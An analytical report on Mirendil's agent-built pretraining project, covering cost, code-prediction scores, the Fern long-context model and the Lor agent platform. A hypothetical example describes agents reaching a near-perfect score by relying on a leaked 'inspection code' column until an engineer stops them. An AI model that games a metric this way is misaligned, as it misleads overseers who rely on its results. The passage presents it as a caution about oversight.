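The assumed price and speed are also uncertain. Vergnes, who trained a small model alone, paid about $2.90 per chip-hour, but his newer chips each performed 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. He therefore got about 2.6 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the estimate assumes. However, he used only eight chips, and a run on thousands would be less efficient.

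Magic, a company that wants to build coding agents and automate AI research, seems to have got less compute for its money. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a run that cost about $0.5 million and used around half as much compute as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so Magic got roughly half as much compute per dollar as in the estimate. Going by these two examples, $10 million buys between 3 × 10²⁴ and 15 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

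### Was it cheap?

$10 million is not much for a model of this size, but other developers have reported similar or lower costs. Magic says its $500,000 run matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the leading open models, with about a fiftieth of the compute. It then trained a model with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and reports that it predicted text better than every open base model available. Magic estimates that matching that result with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million. This is a competitor's projection, not what DeepSeek spent. If V4 Pro took 50 times the compute of Magic's smaller run, it would have cost about $25 million at Magic's prices.

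These figures leave out the cost of developing the recipe. Magic says only that its improvements had been compounding for "a while". DeepSeek's figure for DeepSeek-V3 had the same omission. In December 2024, DeepSeek put the model's training cost at about $5.6 million, and many people took this to be the cost of the whole project, although DeepSeek said in its technical report that the sum excluded earlier research and experiments.

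| Model | Published cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mirendil-Base | less than $10 million | experiments, agents' tokens, data processing and final run |
| Magic, smaller run | about $0.5 million | training run |
| Magic, larger run | about $4 million | training run |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about $5.6 million | final training run |
| Vergnes's 3.8-billion-parameter model | $998 | training run |

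Mirendil deserves credit for including the cost of its experiments in the $10 million. A total without them covers only the cost of repeating a project whose answers are already known, and a newcomer with new data doesn't know the answers. Because the $10 million includes experiments, it isn't directly comparable with the other amounts in the table, and Mirendil's final run cost less than that by an unknown amount.

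Pretraining is also getting cheaper for teams that don't use Mirendil's methods. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, a recent Marin model with 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the formula, that takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $210,000 at the prices assumed above. Snowball's base model used a tenth of the compute of an earlier Marin model and beat it on that model's launch benchmarks. Feuer says the post-trained version is still nine to fifteen months behind the best open models of its size, so it doesn't compete with frontier models. Everything needed to reproduce it is public, so others can check how the team reduced the cost.

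Low cost is therefore weak evidence that small teams can do frontier research with agents, because a skilled team with a good recipe can also produce a cheap model. Mirendil-Base stands out for how few people worked on it, but outsiders know least about that part of the story.

### Two larger models

Mirendil is also pretraining two bigger models. Mirendil-Base-Large will have between 0.5 and 2 trillion parameters, and Mirendil-Base-XL between 2 and 10 trillion. When the company published its report in October, Large was about 80% trained and XL about 19%. A week later, *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026) reported that both were still in training and had no release dates. Mirendil didn't mention either model when it announced its Series A on 12 November, so the October percentages are the latest available.

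杨 reports that the two models were improving about as fast as expected for their size. Developers make such forecasts using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier runs that relate a model's prediction error to its training compute. Magic, for example, trained four models, each with about ten times the compute of the one before, and tested how well they predicted private code. They scored 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte, where lower is better. As is usual, each tenfold increase in compute helped, but by less than the one before.

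A run that falls behind such a forecast often has a hidden fault, such as damaged data or an error in how the chips combine their results. These faults don't crash the run, so the developer may not notice for weeks that the model is learning less than it should. Large and XL were on course, which is a good sign for the agents' code, but Mirendil made both the forecast and the measurement, and XL still had four-fifths of its training to go.

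The $10 million limit applies only to Mirendil-Base, and the larger models could cost much more. If XL had as many active parameters as Kimi K3 and trained on 20 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly $22 million at the prices assumed above. Mirendil can reuse the code and data pipeline, so each new model should need less research. But a larger run uses more chips, more of them fail, and each mistake costs more. If one person and agents can finish XL without serious trouble, that will be stronger evidence than Mirendil-Base that small teams can do frontier research. Accounts of the project don't say whether the same researcher leads all three models.

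### A controlled experiment?

Mirendil calls the project a controlled experiment. The company banned frameworks, distillation, and bought or synthetic data, which rules out some other explanations for the result. But it built only one model and had no comparison case, so nobody knows what would have happened with the same money and data but without the agents.

A useful control would be an experienced team of 30 without agents, working under the same rules and with the same compute. The same researcher working alone would be the most obvious control, and a fair one, but less useful because one person almost certainly couldn't write and debug all that code in three and a half months. If the team's model were much better than Mirendil-Base, the agents would have saved labour but lowered quality. If the two models were about equally good, Mirendil would have direct evidence that agents can replace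 a pretraining team. Using a team as the control could cost another $10 million in compute, plus about $2.6 million in salaries at $300,000 a year each, so it's understandable that a start-up didn't pay for it.

A cheaper option is for one engineer to take a good public recipe, such as Marin's, and train a model on Mirendil's data with the same amount of compute. That would show whether the agents' months of experiments had improved on the public recipe. If they hadn't, the agents' engineering would still be impressive, but a customer could get an equally good model without them.

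Small versions of this test would cost almost nothing. At the prices assumed above, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP costs about $17. Patel and Han separated the effect of data from the effect of recipes by mixing old and new versions of each. Mirendil could do the same by testing its agents' recipe and a public recipe, each with its own data mixture and a public one. Improvements in small models don't always carry over to large ones, so the results wouldn't be conclusive, but they would be much better than no comparison.

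A single success is also little evidence of how often the method works. The researcher may be unusually talented, or may have made a few lucky early decisions. If Mirendil gave the same task to five people and all five produced a good model, luck would be a poor explanation. The least experienced person's result would be even more useful, because Mirendil wants to sell its tools to people who have never pretrained anything.

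Mirendil says that Mirendil-Base did not build itself and that the company has not reached fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. A person chose the ideas and judged the results throughout, and the agents most likely ran on models that someone else had trained. For the process to become recursive, Mirendil's own models would have to be good enough at AI research to help build the next ones. Mirendil-Base couldn't do that when the company published its report, because it was still a base model and post-training had just begun.

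## How good is Mirendil-Base?

In its only test with public scores, which Mirendil ran itself, Mirendil-Base predicted unfamiliar code better than several well-known open models but clearly worse than Kimi K3. Mirendil tested prediction because Mirendil-Base was still a base model.

### Why test a model by prediction?

A base model can score poorly on an ordinary benchmark for reasons unrelated to what it knows. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's technical report on its model of that name, gives several examples. Multiple-choice tests require a model to handle the format, which usually only surprisingly large models can do. One mathematics benchmark accepts an answer only if the model puts it inside a particular formatting command. A programming benchmark mixes the Windows and Unix ways of ending a line, which can cause errors even when the model knows how to write the program.

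A prediction test measures how much probability the model gives to each next token in a real file. The model predicts each token from the real text before it, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions. The test is also quick and needs no second model to grade the answers.

The usual score is bits per byte, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct token a probability p, its penalty for that token is −ln p. Adding up the penalties gives the negative log-likelihood, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Then

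bits per byte = total negative log-likelihood in nats ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Dividing by ln 2 turns nats into bits. Suppose a file consists of the 12 bytes "return total", split into two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The penalties are 0.69 and 2.08 nats, or 1 bit and 3 bits. The score is the total of 4 bits divided by 12 bytes, or 0.33 bits per byte.

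The formula divides by bytes because a file has the same number of bytes for every model, while the number of tokens depends on how each model splits the text. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to *Kimi K3*, while Microsoft's model has 200,019. A model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions per file, so an average per token would be misleading.

### Second place

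杨 reports that Mirendil tested models on seven outside code repositories that were not in the training data, and that Mirendil-Base had the second-best average. 字母榜 names five rivals, all large mixture-of-experts models, but gives scores for only two of the six models.

| Place | Model | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kimi K3 | post-trained | 0.193 |
| 2 | Mirendil-Base | base | 0.222 |
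| 3 | GLM-5.3 | probably post-trained | not reported |
| 4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | base | not reported |
| 5 | Nemotron-550B-Base | base | not reported |
| not reported | Inkling | probably post-trained | not reported |

Mirendil also tested the models on its own internal code. The two published scores probably come from the test on the seven outside repositories, because 字母榜 says they are for "new code repositories" and its ranking matches 杨's account of that test.

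字母榜 calls the score cross-entropy, the average penalty, but gives no unit. The unit is almost certainly bits per byte. Microsoft AI tested six base models on private code, and they had similar scores, between 0.2401 and 0.2594 bits per byte. If Mirendil's figures were in nats per token, a score of 0.222 would be about 0.08 bits per byte, assuming four bytes per token. That would be a third of the best score in Microsoft's test, which is hard to believe.

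If the unit is right, the scores measure how far each model could compress the code. A 10,000-byte file takes up 80,000 bits. With a suitable compression program, Kimi K3 could store it in 1,930 bits and Mirendil-Base in 2,220, which is 15% more. For a typical four-byte token, these scores correspond to giving the correct token a probability of about 59% for Kimi K3 and 54% for Mirendil-Base.

Kimi K3's lead over Mirendil-Base is bigger than it looks. It is nearly three times the improvement DeepSeek made in Microsoft's test between V3.2, which scored 0.2505, and V4 Pro, which scored 0.2401. In Magic's test, going from 0.222 to 0.194 took a hundred times as much compute. The three tests used different files, so these comparisons are rough, but 字母榜's description of Mirendil-Base as closing in on the leading models seems generous if those models include Kimi K3.

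Second place is a strong result for a model of Mirendil-Base's size. It has at most 500 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Kimi K3. It also beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Microsoft AI says has 1.6 trillion.

Mirendil hasn't shown how its model compares with the frontier, because the list of rivals includes nothing from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google's Gemini family. Those models are hard to include because an evaluator needs the probability the model gave to every token in the file, and Microsoft AI points out that most companies that sell online access to their models don't provide it. Microsoft AI therefore tested only models whose parameters anyone can download.

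The published accounts also don't say how close GLM-5.3, in third place, was to Mirendil-Base. If GLM-5.3 scored 0.223, a different choice of seven repositories could easily have reversed their order, but if it scored 0.240, Mirendil-Base's second place is fairly secure.

### Who wrote the test code?

The AI researcher Chenglei Si has argued that a test on agent-written code rewards whichever model trained on more such code. Agents have habits, which may include writing a comment above every function or reusing the same few variable names. A model trained on a lot of their code will predict those habits well without being any better at programming.

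The objection is strongest for Mirendil's internal code, since agents presumably wrote nearly all of it. Mirendil probably had an advantage on it because it built its dataset in the second half of 2026 and could include very recent code. Other developers have older data, and some deliberately avoid AI-written text. Microsoft AI's GitHub data ends in June 2025, and the company tried to remove AI-generated material from all its sources. Mirendil's comparison doesn't include Microsoft AI's model, but a similar model would score lower on agent-written code simply because its developers excluded such code from its training data.

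Testing on seven outside repositories only partly answers Si. Mirendil-Base still came second there, without any advantage from knowing Mirendil's own style. But programmers everywhere use agents now, so a new repository may well contain plenty of agent-written code too. Choosing older repositories would reduce that problem, but the models are more likely to have seen old code in training. Neither 字母榜 nor 杨 names the repositories or says how much of the code humans wrote.

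Mirendil could settle this by paying a few programmers to write new code without AI, keeping that code private, and testing Mirendil-Base on it. Microsoft AI did something similar for its other subjects by commissioning test material from outside suppliers. If Mirendil-Base kept its ranking on the hand-written code, Si's objection would be much weaker.

### Post-trained rivals

Pretraining rewards a model for exactly what this test measures. Post-training usually makes it somewhat worse at predicting ordinary files, because real repositories are full of things that no trainer would reward. If the next line of a file is the comment "fix this later", a base model might give it a probability of 10%, a loss of 3.3 bits, while a post-trained model might give it 2%, a loss of 5.6 bits.

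字母榜 points out that Kimi K3 won the test despite its post-training, so its underlying lead over Mirendil-Base is probably larger than 0.029. The released version also stores its parameters in a compact four-bit format, and the rounding may worsen its result a little more, although Kimi K3's developers trained the model to tolerate it.

Mirendil probably tested the post-trained versions of GLM-5.3 and Inkling, since neither name includes "Base". That would have put them at a disadvantage, so Mirendil-Base's lead over them is weaker evidence of its quality than it appears. GLM-5.3 still finished ahead of two base models, and its own base version might have matched or beaten Mirendil-Base.

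That leaves DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Nemotron-550B-Base, two large base models from established developers, as the fair comparisons. Mirendil-Base predicts code better than both, which is still impressive for one researcher with agents.

### A specialist among generalists

Mirendil-Base is a model for code, whereas its rivals also have to cover subjects such as history and medicine, and Kimi K3 handles images too. Specialising helps a model with code. Microsoft AI trained 183 small models, in three sizes, on 61 mixtures of web pages, code and other data. Among the best mixtures for a given size, those that made a model better at predicting code made it worse at predicting web pages.

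This limits what one can infer from a code score. In Microsoft's comparison, the six models finished in the same order on code, general questions, science and mathematics, so the code result alone would have been a good guide to the rest. One shouldn't expect the same of Mirendil-Base, which could be second on code and far behind on everything else.

But the advantage may be smaller than it seems, because general models also train on a lot of code. Code made up 54.6% of the 30 trillion tokens in Microsoft's main pretraining run, or 16.4 trillion tokens. Training only on code for the same number of tokens would less than double that amount. Much of the extra would be repetition, since Microsoft had only 7.4 trillion unique tokens of code and already used each more than twice on average.

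Whether the comparison is fair depends on what Mirendil wants to prove with it. For a customer who needs a coding model, it doesn't matter that a rival model used some of its capacity on unrelated subjects such as medieval history. But the result can't show that one person with agents can match a large laboratory's general model, because Mirendil didn't try to teach Mirendil-Base most of what a general model has to learn.

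### Could the answers have leaked?

Even a small leak of the test files into the training data would matter. Suppose a model scores 0.25 on code it has never seen and 0.02 on code it has memorised. If it has memorised 5% of the test, its score improves from 0.25 to 0.2385, which is about 40% of the gap between Kimi K3 and Mirendil-Base.

杨 reports that the seven repositories were not part of the training data, but doesn't explain how Mirendil checked this. Leaving out the repositories themselves isn't enough, because programmers often copy one another's code and GitHub holds many near-identical versions of popular projects. Microsoft AI searched its training data for passages that closely matched its tests, using overlapping runs of 20 words or tokens and counting anything at least 80% similar as a match. This removed many leaked examples but missed some, so Microsoft AI also built private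 tests. The one for code used the software it had written to train its own models.

It is also unclear whether the rival models were trained on code from the seven repositories. If they were, their scores are inflated, and Mirendil-Base's result is better than it looks. New repositories make this less likely if the code in them is also new.

### Outside tests and the larger models

Neyshabur promised independent evaluations of the model, but published reports included none by the time of the Series A. In its announcement on 12 November, Mirendil called Mirendil-Base "a competitive coding model" and gave no scores. Fern, the model's post-trained version, wasn't yet available for outsiders to try.

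Cost can't be the obstacle to running this test. If Mirendil-Base has 20 billion active parameters, scoring ten million bytes of code, or about 2.5 million tokens, takes 10¹⁷ FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier for the training run, one chip could do this in about four minutes for 17 cents. Mirendil wouldn't have to release the model, because an evaluator could bring secret files, run the test on Mirendil's computers and publish the scores of all six models.

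Outside testing would be even more useful for the two larger models, because the company's supporters make bigger claims about them. Hamid, the Kleiner Perkins investor, has said that the larger runs already outperform Kimi K3. Neither 字母榜 nor 杨 gives a score for either model to support this.

字母榜 reports that Mirendil-Base-XL, with 19% of its training done, had almost caught up with Mirendil-Base-Large at 80%. This may be an ordinary result. If XL has four times as many active parameters as Large and both train on the same number of tokens, XL at 19% has used nearly as much compute as Large at 80%, because 4 × 19 is 76. Models with the same recipe and about the same compute should have similar scores.

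Hamid could still be right. Scores often improve noticeably near the end of a run, when the training program makes progressively smaller changes to the parameters, and Large was close to that stage in October. But Large would have to beat Mirendil-Base by more than 0.029 bits per byte to pass Kimi K3 on the outside repositories. If Mirendil's models improved with compute at the rate Magic's did, that would take about a hundred times the compute of Mirendil-Base, so Large would need a much better recipe as well as more chips.

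## What can Fern do with ten million tokens?

Fern 0.1 can take in about half a million lines of code at once. In Mirendil's own tests, it always found a single fact hidden in a maximum-length text, but it answered fewer than half of the questions that required several facts.

Mirendil made Fern by briefly post-training Mirendil-Base, and described the model in *Introducing Fern* in October 2026. According to 杨, Fern accepts text and code, and Mirendil presents it as an efficient model for agents that handle large volumes of work. It is intended for AI researchers, who might ask it to find out from a training log why a run failed, explain a large codebase, or check training data for duplicates and leaked test answers.

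Mirendil estimates that ten million tokens is about 23 MB of code, enough for a codebase the size of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's pretraining framework. It is also enough for a few dozen to more than a hundred complete records of agents' work. A model with a smaller context window has to process such material in pieces or search it for the relevant parts.

Mirendil argues that more parameters make a model more capable by letting it store more general knowledge, and that a longer context does so by letting it use more information about the task, 杨 reports. Context matters a lot in research, because last night's failed experiment isn't in any model's training data. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* describes a hypothetical window of ten billion tokens, a thousand times Fern's. A model with that window might go on learning after its release simply by keeping its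 experience in context. Epoch AI considers current systems' inability to do this one of the biggest limits on their usefulness.

Fern's window holds somewhat less text than its ten million tokens suggest. Fitting 23 MB into it means 2.3 bytes per token, while four is more typical. At four bytes per token, the same code would take fewer than six million tokens. Mirendil's 23 MB figure may be a cautious estimate, but context windows are better compared by how much text they hold than by token count.

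### Why long contexts are expensive

In standard attention, the model compares each token with every token before it. A text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons, so a text ten times as long requires a hundred times as many. One million tokens require about 500 billion comparisons, and ten million require about 50 trillion.

We can estimate how much computation that could take using a hypothetical model with 60 layers. Each layer has 64 attention heads, which run separate attention calculations in parallel, and each head represents a token as a list of 128 numbers. For every pair of tokens, a head does about 512 operations, half to compare the two tokens and half to pass information from one to the other.

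50 trillion pairs × 60 layers × 64 heads × 512 ≈ 10²⁰ FLOP

At the chip speed and price assumed earlier for pretraining, reading the text once takes 68 chip-hours and costs about $170. Reading one million tokens would cost $1.70. If the model has 20 billion active parameters, the rest of the arithmetic for ten million tokens costs about 70 cents.

Memory is the other expense. For each token, every layer stores a key, which the model compares with later tokens, and a value, the information that it passes on to them. Several heads usually share one set of keys and values, so suppose there are eight key-value heads in each layer and each number takes up two bytes. The memory for one token is

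2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

= 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes

The keys and values for ten million tokens then take up about 2.5 TB, roughly 100,000 times as much as the 23 MB of code. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so it would take about 31 of these chips to hold them for one user. The chips would also have to reread all 2.5 TB for every token the model wrote, and an agent may write thousands of tokens per task.

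Real models have the same problem. Magic estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, would need 638 H100 chips per user for this storage alone with a context of 100 million tokens (quoted in Willison, 2024). Memory grows in proportion to context length, so ten million tokens would still take about 64 chips. Magic said its own 100-million-token model needed only a small fraction of one chip's memory.

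Sparse attention can cut the arithmetic by comparing each token with only a selection of the earlier ones. If the selection never exceeds 2,000 tokens, a text of ten million tokens requires at most 20 billion comparisons instead of 50 trillion. The start-up Subquadratic uses this approach, and its *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) says that the model's compute per token stays the same at any length. The company's timings fit that claim. Savant starts to answer after 10.28 seconds with one million tokens and 45 seconds with four million, so four times the text takes 4.4 times as long. If the model compared every pair, and those comparisons took up most of the time, it would take about 16 times as long.

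The model may skip something important because it has to choose which earlier tokens to look at before it has compared them all properly. Choosing well is fairly easy when the question contains the phrase to look for, but harder when a line in a log is relevant only because of something in another file.

Little is known about how Fern handles these hardware demands. 字母榜 mentions the base model's improved architecture but doesn't describe its attention mechanism. Using 31 chips for one conversation would be a strange choice for a model meant for large volumes of agent work, so Fern almost certainly needs fewer chips per conversation than the hypothetical model above.

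### Finding facts and combining them

A model can accept ten million tokens and still use them poorly. Mirendil tested Fern on RULER, a benchmark that hides information in long texts. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), a Stanford comparison of models on long inputs, describes RULER as 13 tasks in four categories: retrieval, tracing a chain of references, aggregation (collecting information from all over the text) and question answering. Mirendil reports these results at ten million tokens.

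| Task | What the model has to do | Fern's score |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden item | find one planted fact in unrelated text | 100% |
| Several keys | find the right fact among similar planted ones | 90% |
| Multi-step questions | combine facts from different places | 45% |

Suppose the planted fact is "the code for Lisbon is 4172". In the first task, the model has to report Lisbon's code. In the second, the text also contains codes for Porto, Madrid and many other cities, and the model must not mix them up. A multi-step question might ask for the code of the city where a certain novelist was born, without naming Lisbon. The model then has to find the birthplace in one document and the code in another.

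An ordinary search program could do the first two tasks perfectly in under a second, because the question contains the word to search for. The third task is the one that justifies using a language model, and Fern does worst on it. If Fern had an independent 90% chance of finding each of the two facts, it would find both 81% of the time. It scored 45%, so it seems to have trouble with more than retrieval. It may miss a relevant passage when the wording differs from the question, or it may find both passages and connect them wrongly.

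Length may not fully explain Fern's 45% score on multi-step questions, since some of them are difficult even on a single page. If Fern answers 60% of them correctly in a short text, the extra length lowered its score by 15 percentage points, but if it answers 90%, the drop was 45 points. In the first case customers would want a better model, while in the second they could get better answers by giving Fern less to read. 杨 reports that Mirendil regards RULER as a basic check and plans to publish fuller long-context results later.

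The work Mirendil has in mind is mostly of the third kind. For example, a training run might fail on its ninth day. The log shows the error, a configuration file shows that somebody changed the batch size on day six, and an agent's notes from day two record why the old size was necessary. Diagnosing the failure requires all three, though each is useful on its own.

Code adds a further complication because facts in it change. A program can give a variable one value in the first file and another in the fifth. A model that finds only the first value gives the wrong answer, even if it read that value correctly. *StateBench* (Wiggers, 2026) presents a test from the research institute Ai2 of how well models track such changes over long documents. RULER's hidden-item tasks don't test this, because a planted fact stays true throughout the text.

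Chroma, which makes search technology for AI applications, similarly criticizes tests with a single hidden item as simple word-matching tasks that don't represent how people use long contexts in practice. Chroma has a commercial reason to say so, because a model that could reliably read everything would need less searching. But Fern's scores support the criticism, since its perfect result on one hidden item would have been a very poor predictor of its result on multi-step questions.

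### Read everything or search?

The main alternative to a huge context window is an agent that searches. To fix a bug, for example, it might look for the error message, open the file that mentions it, and follow a reference to another file, reading perhaps 50,000 tokens in all. This is far cheaper, and models generally handle shorter texts more easily. Yang says Mirendil expects longer contexts to reduce the need for outside search tools.

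Mirendil's case is strongest when nobody knows what to search for. An engineer reviewing a hundred agent records may want to know whether the agents keep making the same mistake, which may look different each time. A search needs a word to look for, but a model with all the records in context could in principle find the pattern. That would require Fern to be good at aggregation, which none of the three results in the table measures.

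Auditing training data is a less convincing use. A collection the size of Marin's would fill Fern's window about 2.5 million times. Fern couldn't match a document with its duplicate in another window, and Marin's team removed its duplicates with ordinary software. Fern could still be useful for reading a sample and describing its problems.

### How good is Fern as an agent?

Mirendil also published Fern's scores on four benchmarks for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a model gets 500 real bug reports from open-source projects and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Fern solved 73.4%, which would have been close to the best score in 2025 but is now well behind. Subquadratic's first model, SubQ, reached 82.4% in May 2026, according to daily.dev's *The context window has been shattered*. That was just ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models have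 since replaced both.

The gap is larger on DeepSWE, another software engineering benchmark, where Fern scored 44.2%. Subquadratic reports 66.4% for Savant but calls Savant's coding performance only "competitive", so the best models probably score even higher.

Fern scored 53.2% on SWE Atlas QnA, a set of questions about how a codebase works. Of the four benchmarks, this is the closest to Mirendil's intended use for Fern. With about half of its answers right, Fern could be quite useful to an engineer who checks them, but it would be dangerous to let an agent act on them unchecked.

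Fern's lowest score is 6.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the model completes tasks by typing commands, as an engineer does when setting up software or running an experiment. Benchmark developers tend to make each new version hard for the models available at the time, so other models may score low too. The result is still awkward for a company whose agents are supposed to run experiments, and it makes it unlikely that Fern could replace whatever models did the engineering for Mirendil-Base.

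Small differences between companies' scores on these tests mean little, because an agent's result depends on the program around the model. That program controls which tools the model has, how long it can work and what output it gets when a command fails. Some developers also let a model try several times and choose the best attempt. A change of setup can easily move a score by a few points, though it probably doesn't explain the 22-point gap between Fern and Savant on DeepSWE.

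Fern's short post-training is a more likely cause. Fern started from Mirendil-Base, which was good at predicting code, but the established laboratories have spent years building practice tasks for agents. Mirendil calls this version 0.1 and promises frequent updates. If the scores rise quickly over the next few versions, that would support the company's claim that a small team can keep up.

Models with much smaller context windows do well on tests like the four agent benchmarks, so Fern's scores on them don't show whether ten million tokens makes it a better agent. RULER tests the long window but involves no agent work. Customers would be paying for agent work that uses the long window. Mirendil could measure how much the window helps by giving Fern old failed training runs with known causes, first with the complete logs in its context and then with a search tool and a window of 200,000 tokens.

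### Rivals and release

Several developers had announced windows of this size before Mirendil did.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Context window, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 10 million |
| SubQ | Subquadratic | May 2026 | 12 million |
| Protea | Refiant | July 2026 | 10 million |
| Fern 0.1 | Mirendil | October 2026 | 10 million |
| SubQ Savant | Subquadratic | December 2026 | 4 million |

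Fern has the better published result on the simplest test. It found 100% of hidden items at ten million tokens, while daily.dev reports that SubQ found 92.1% at 12 million. However, the two companies may have hidden different things in different texts.

Savant scored 92.6% on RULER at four million tokens. This isn't comparable with Fern's 45% on multi-step questions, because it is probably an average over all 13 RULER tasks, eight of which are retrieval. If Savant scored 100% on those eight, it averaged about 81% on the other five. That would be much higher than Fern's score, but Savant had less than half as many tokens to read, and some of those five tasks may be easier.

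Subquadratic's own plans show that the size of a context window proves little. In May the company aimed for 50 million tokens by the last quarter of the year. The model it released in December has four million, a third of what it offered in May, and the announcement puts more emphasis on accuracy, speed and reasoning. Perhaps the longer window was too hard to make reliable, or customers didn't need it.

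Developers could apply for early access to Fern in October, 杨 reports, but Mirendil hadn't released it by 13 November, according to EconoTimes. No independent test had appeared by then either. People can already try a window of ten million tokens with Refiant's Protea. Refiant launched it in July and says its window is among the largest ever offered to the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026).

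## What is Lor, and who would use it?

Lor is Mirendil's platform for running large groups of AI agents on research and engineering work. A user sets a goal, and hundreds of agents can write code and run experiments for days or weeks, according to *狂揽80亿！前Anthropic员工押注RSI，谷歌英伟达都投了* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 智东西. Mirendil opened a private test of Lor on 28 October 2026. In mid-November, the test was still free and invitation-only, and EconoTimes reported that Mirendil had given no date for a general release. Lor works on macOS, Linux and the web, and Mirendil plans versions for Windows, iOS and Android.

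智东西 describes two of Mirendil's own runs. In one, 102 agents built environments from 100 pull requests (proposed code changes) for PyTorch, the machine learning library. These environments are probably practice tasks for training other agents, each with a problem to fix and tests that check the fix. The agents took eight minutes each on average, or 13.6 hours in total, so the user waited only a few minutes if they all ran at once. In the other, agents worked overnight on LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets software call many companies' models, and found and fixed a security flaw.

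Both are software jobs, and the first divides into 100 independent pieces. Mirendil also wants to reach researchers in drug discovery, chemistry, biology and robotics, whose problems are usually messier.

### A job from start to finish

MoveTheNeedle.news illustrates Lor with a hypothetical robotics team that wants a model to detect machines drifting out of alignment. The details that follow are also hypothetical. The team looks after 40 robot arms that record their motor currents and joint positions. Twelve times in the past six months, an arm has drifted far enough to spoil parts, and the team wants a day's warning next time.

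The engineers first have to turn this into a goal that agents can measure. Accuracy would be a bad choice, because a model that never raised an alarm would be right 99.8% of the time. If the model checks every arm once an hour, it makes 28,800 checks in a 30-day month. With two cases of drift a month and 24 hours of warning for each, only 48 of those checks should raise an alarm.

False alarms matter too. If the model wrongly raised an alarm on one healthy check in a thousand, the technicians would get about 29 false alarms a month and two real cases, and they would soon stop checking the alarms. The engineers might therefore ask for the model that catches the most cases with no more than five false alarms a month. The right limit depends on the cost of stopping a healthy arm and the cost of letting a faulty one run, and the agents can't learn either from the sensor data.

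Next, the team chooses the machines. 智东西 explains that an agent decides what to run and Lor sends the command to a machine the user has picked. Agents work only on machines the user has added, and the user can remove one at any time. The team could add the computer that stores the logs and a few rented chips, but leave out the computers that control the arms. Some data would probably still leave the building, because a model hosted by another company has to receive any part of a log that an agent reads.

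Some agents might then clean the logs while others train different kinds of model, though published accounts don't explain how Lor's agents divide up a job. One agent finds that the clocks on three of the arms are an hour slow and corrects the times. Another sees that a run has crashed for lack of memory and restarts it with smaller batches. They request more chips when they need them and release them afterwards. After four days, they have trained 1,000 models.

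Users can follow individual agents and stop them, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. Suppose an engineer checks on the second day and finds that one group of agents has an almost perfect score. Their models rely on a column in the log called "inspection code", which predicts drift very well but is useless for an early warning because technicians fill it in after they have found a fault. An agent might work this out, but an engineer who has filled in that column would see the problem at once, stop the group and delete the column.

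The engineers also have to judge the winning model, and having so many agents makes this harder. Suppose the team keeps four of the 12 cases for testing. A poor model with a 50% chance of catching each case will catch all four one time in 16. If the agents test 1,000 such models, about 62 will get a perfect score by luck. The team should hide the four cases from the agents, let them choose a model using the other eight, and test only that model on the hidden ones. After that, an engineer could loosen a joint on a spare arm and see whether the alarm goes off.

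So the engineers decide what counts as an early warning, which data to trust and whether the result is good enough to use. The agents do nearly everything in between. This helps a team that knows robots but can't program a training run, though the team still needs somebody who knows why a perfect score on four cases may mean very little. Mirendil's own researcher presumably knew this already. Adding more agents also can't make up for having only 12 cases to learn from.

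### Two thousand agents and an answer key

Prime Intellect, which sells computing and tools for training models, has published a much fuller account of how a large group of agents works. It launched a coding agent called Prime Agent in August, then had the agent rewrite its own program in Rust, a different programming language, to make it faster and more reliable. According to *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026), the job took two weeks, 2,209 agents and about 229 billion tokens, and the agents sent one another 16,758 messages.

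The agents ran on two ordinary computers without AI chips, each of which could support more than 100 agents at a time, so probably only hundreds were working at any moment. Mirendil says Lor can also handle hundreds at once. The agents sent heavy work, such as compiling code, to more than 10,000 sandboxes (isolated temporary machines).

One agent at the top divided the work and wrote none of the new program. For each piece, a planner studied the old program and specified what the new code had to do. An implementer wrote the code. A reviewer, running on a different model, looked for reasons it was wrong, and a verifier then tested it on a fresh machine. If the code failed either check, it went back to the implementer with the findings. Thomas and colleagues separated these jobs because an agent is biased when it evaluates code it has written.

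The people mostly built the checks, which ran the old and new programs side by side on the same input and compared what appeared on the screen, character by character. The checks also compared the requests that each program sent to a language model. They let the team cut back on human review, although the team found most of the remaining bugs by using the new version.

This is impressive, but the agents could always check what the new program should do by running the old one. The robotics team has no old drift detector to run, and the closest substitute is its 12 past cases. Prime Intellect's project is therefore good evidence that a platform like Lor can finish a huge job with a precise specification, but much weaker evidence that it can do research, where people often don't know what a correct answer would look like.

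The coding-tool company Cursor had tried something similar earlier in the year. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) summarises its experiments, in which hundreds of agents worked on a single project and wrote over a million lines of code. Planner agents created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. In July, *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compared Cursor's older and newer systems by having each build SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. The newer system coordinated its agents better and achieved similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

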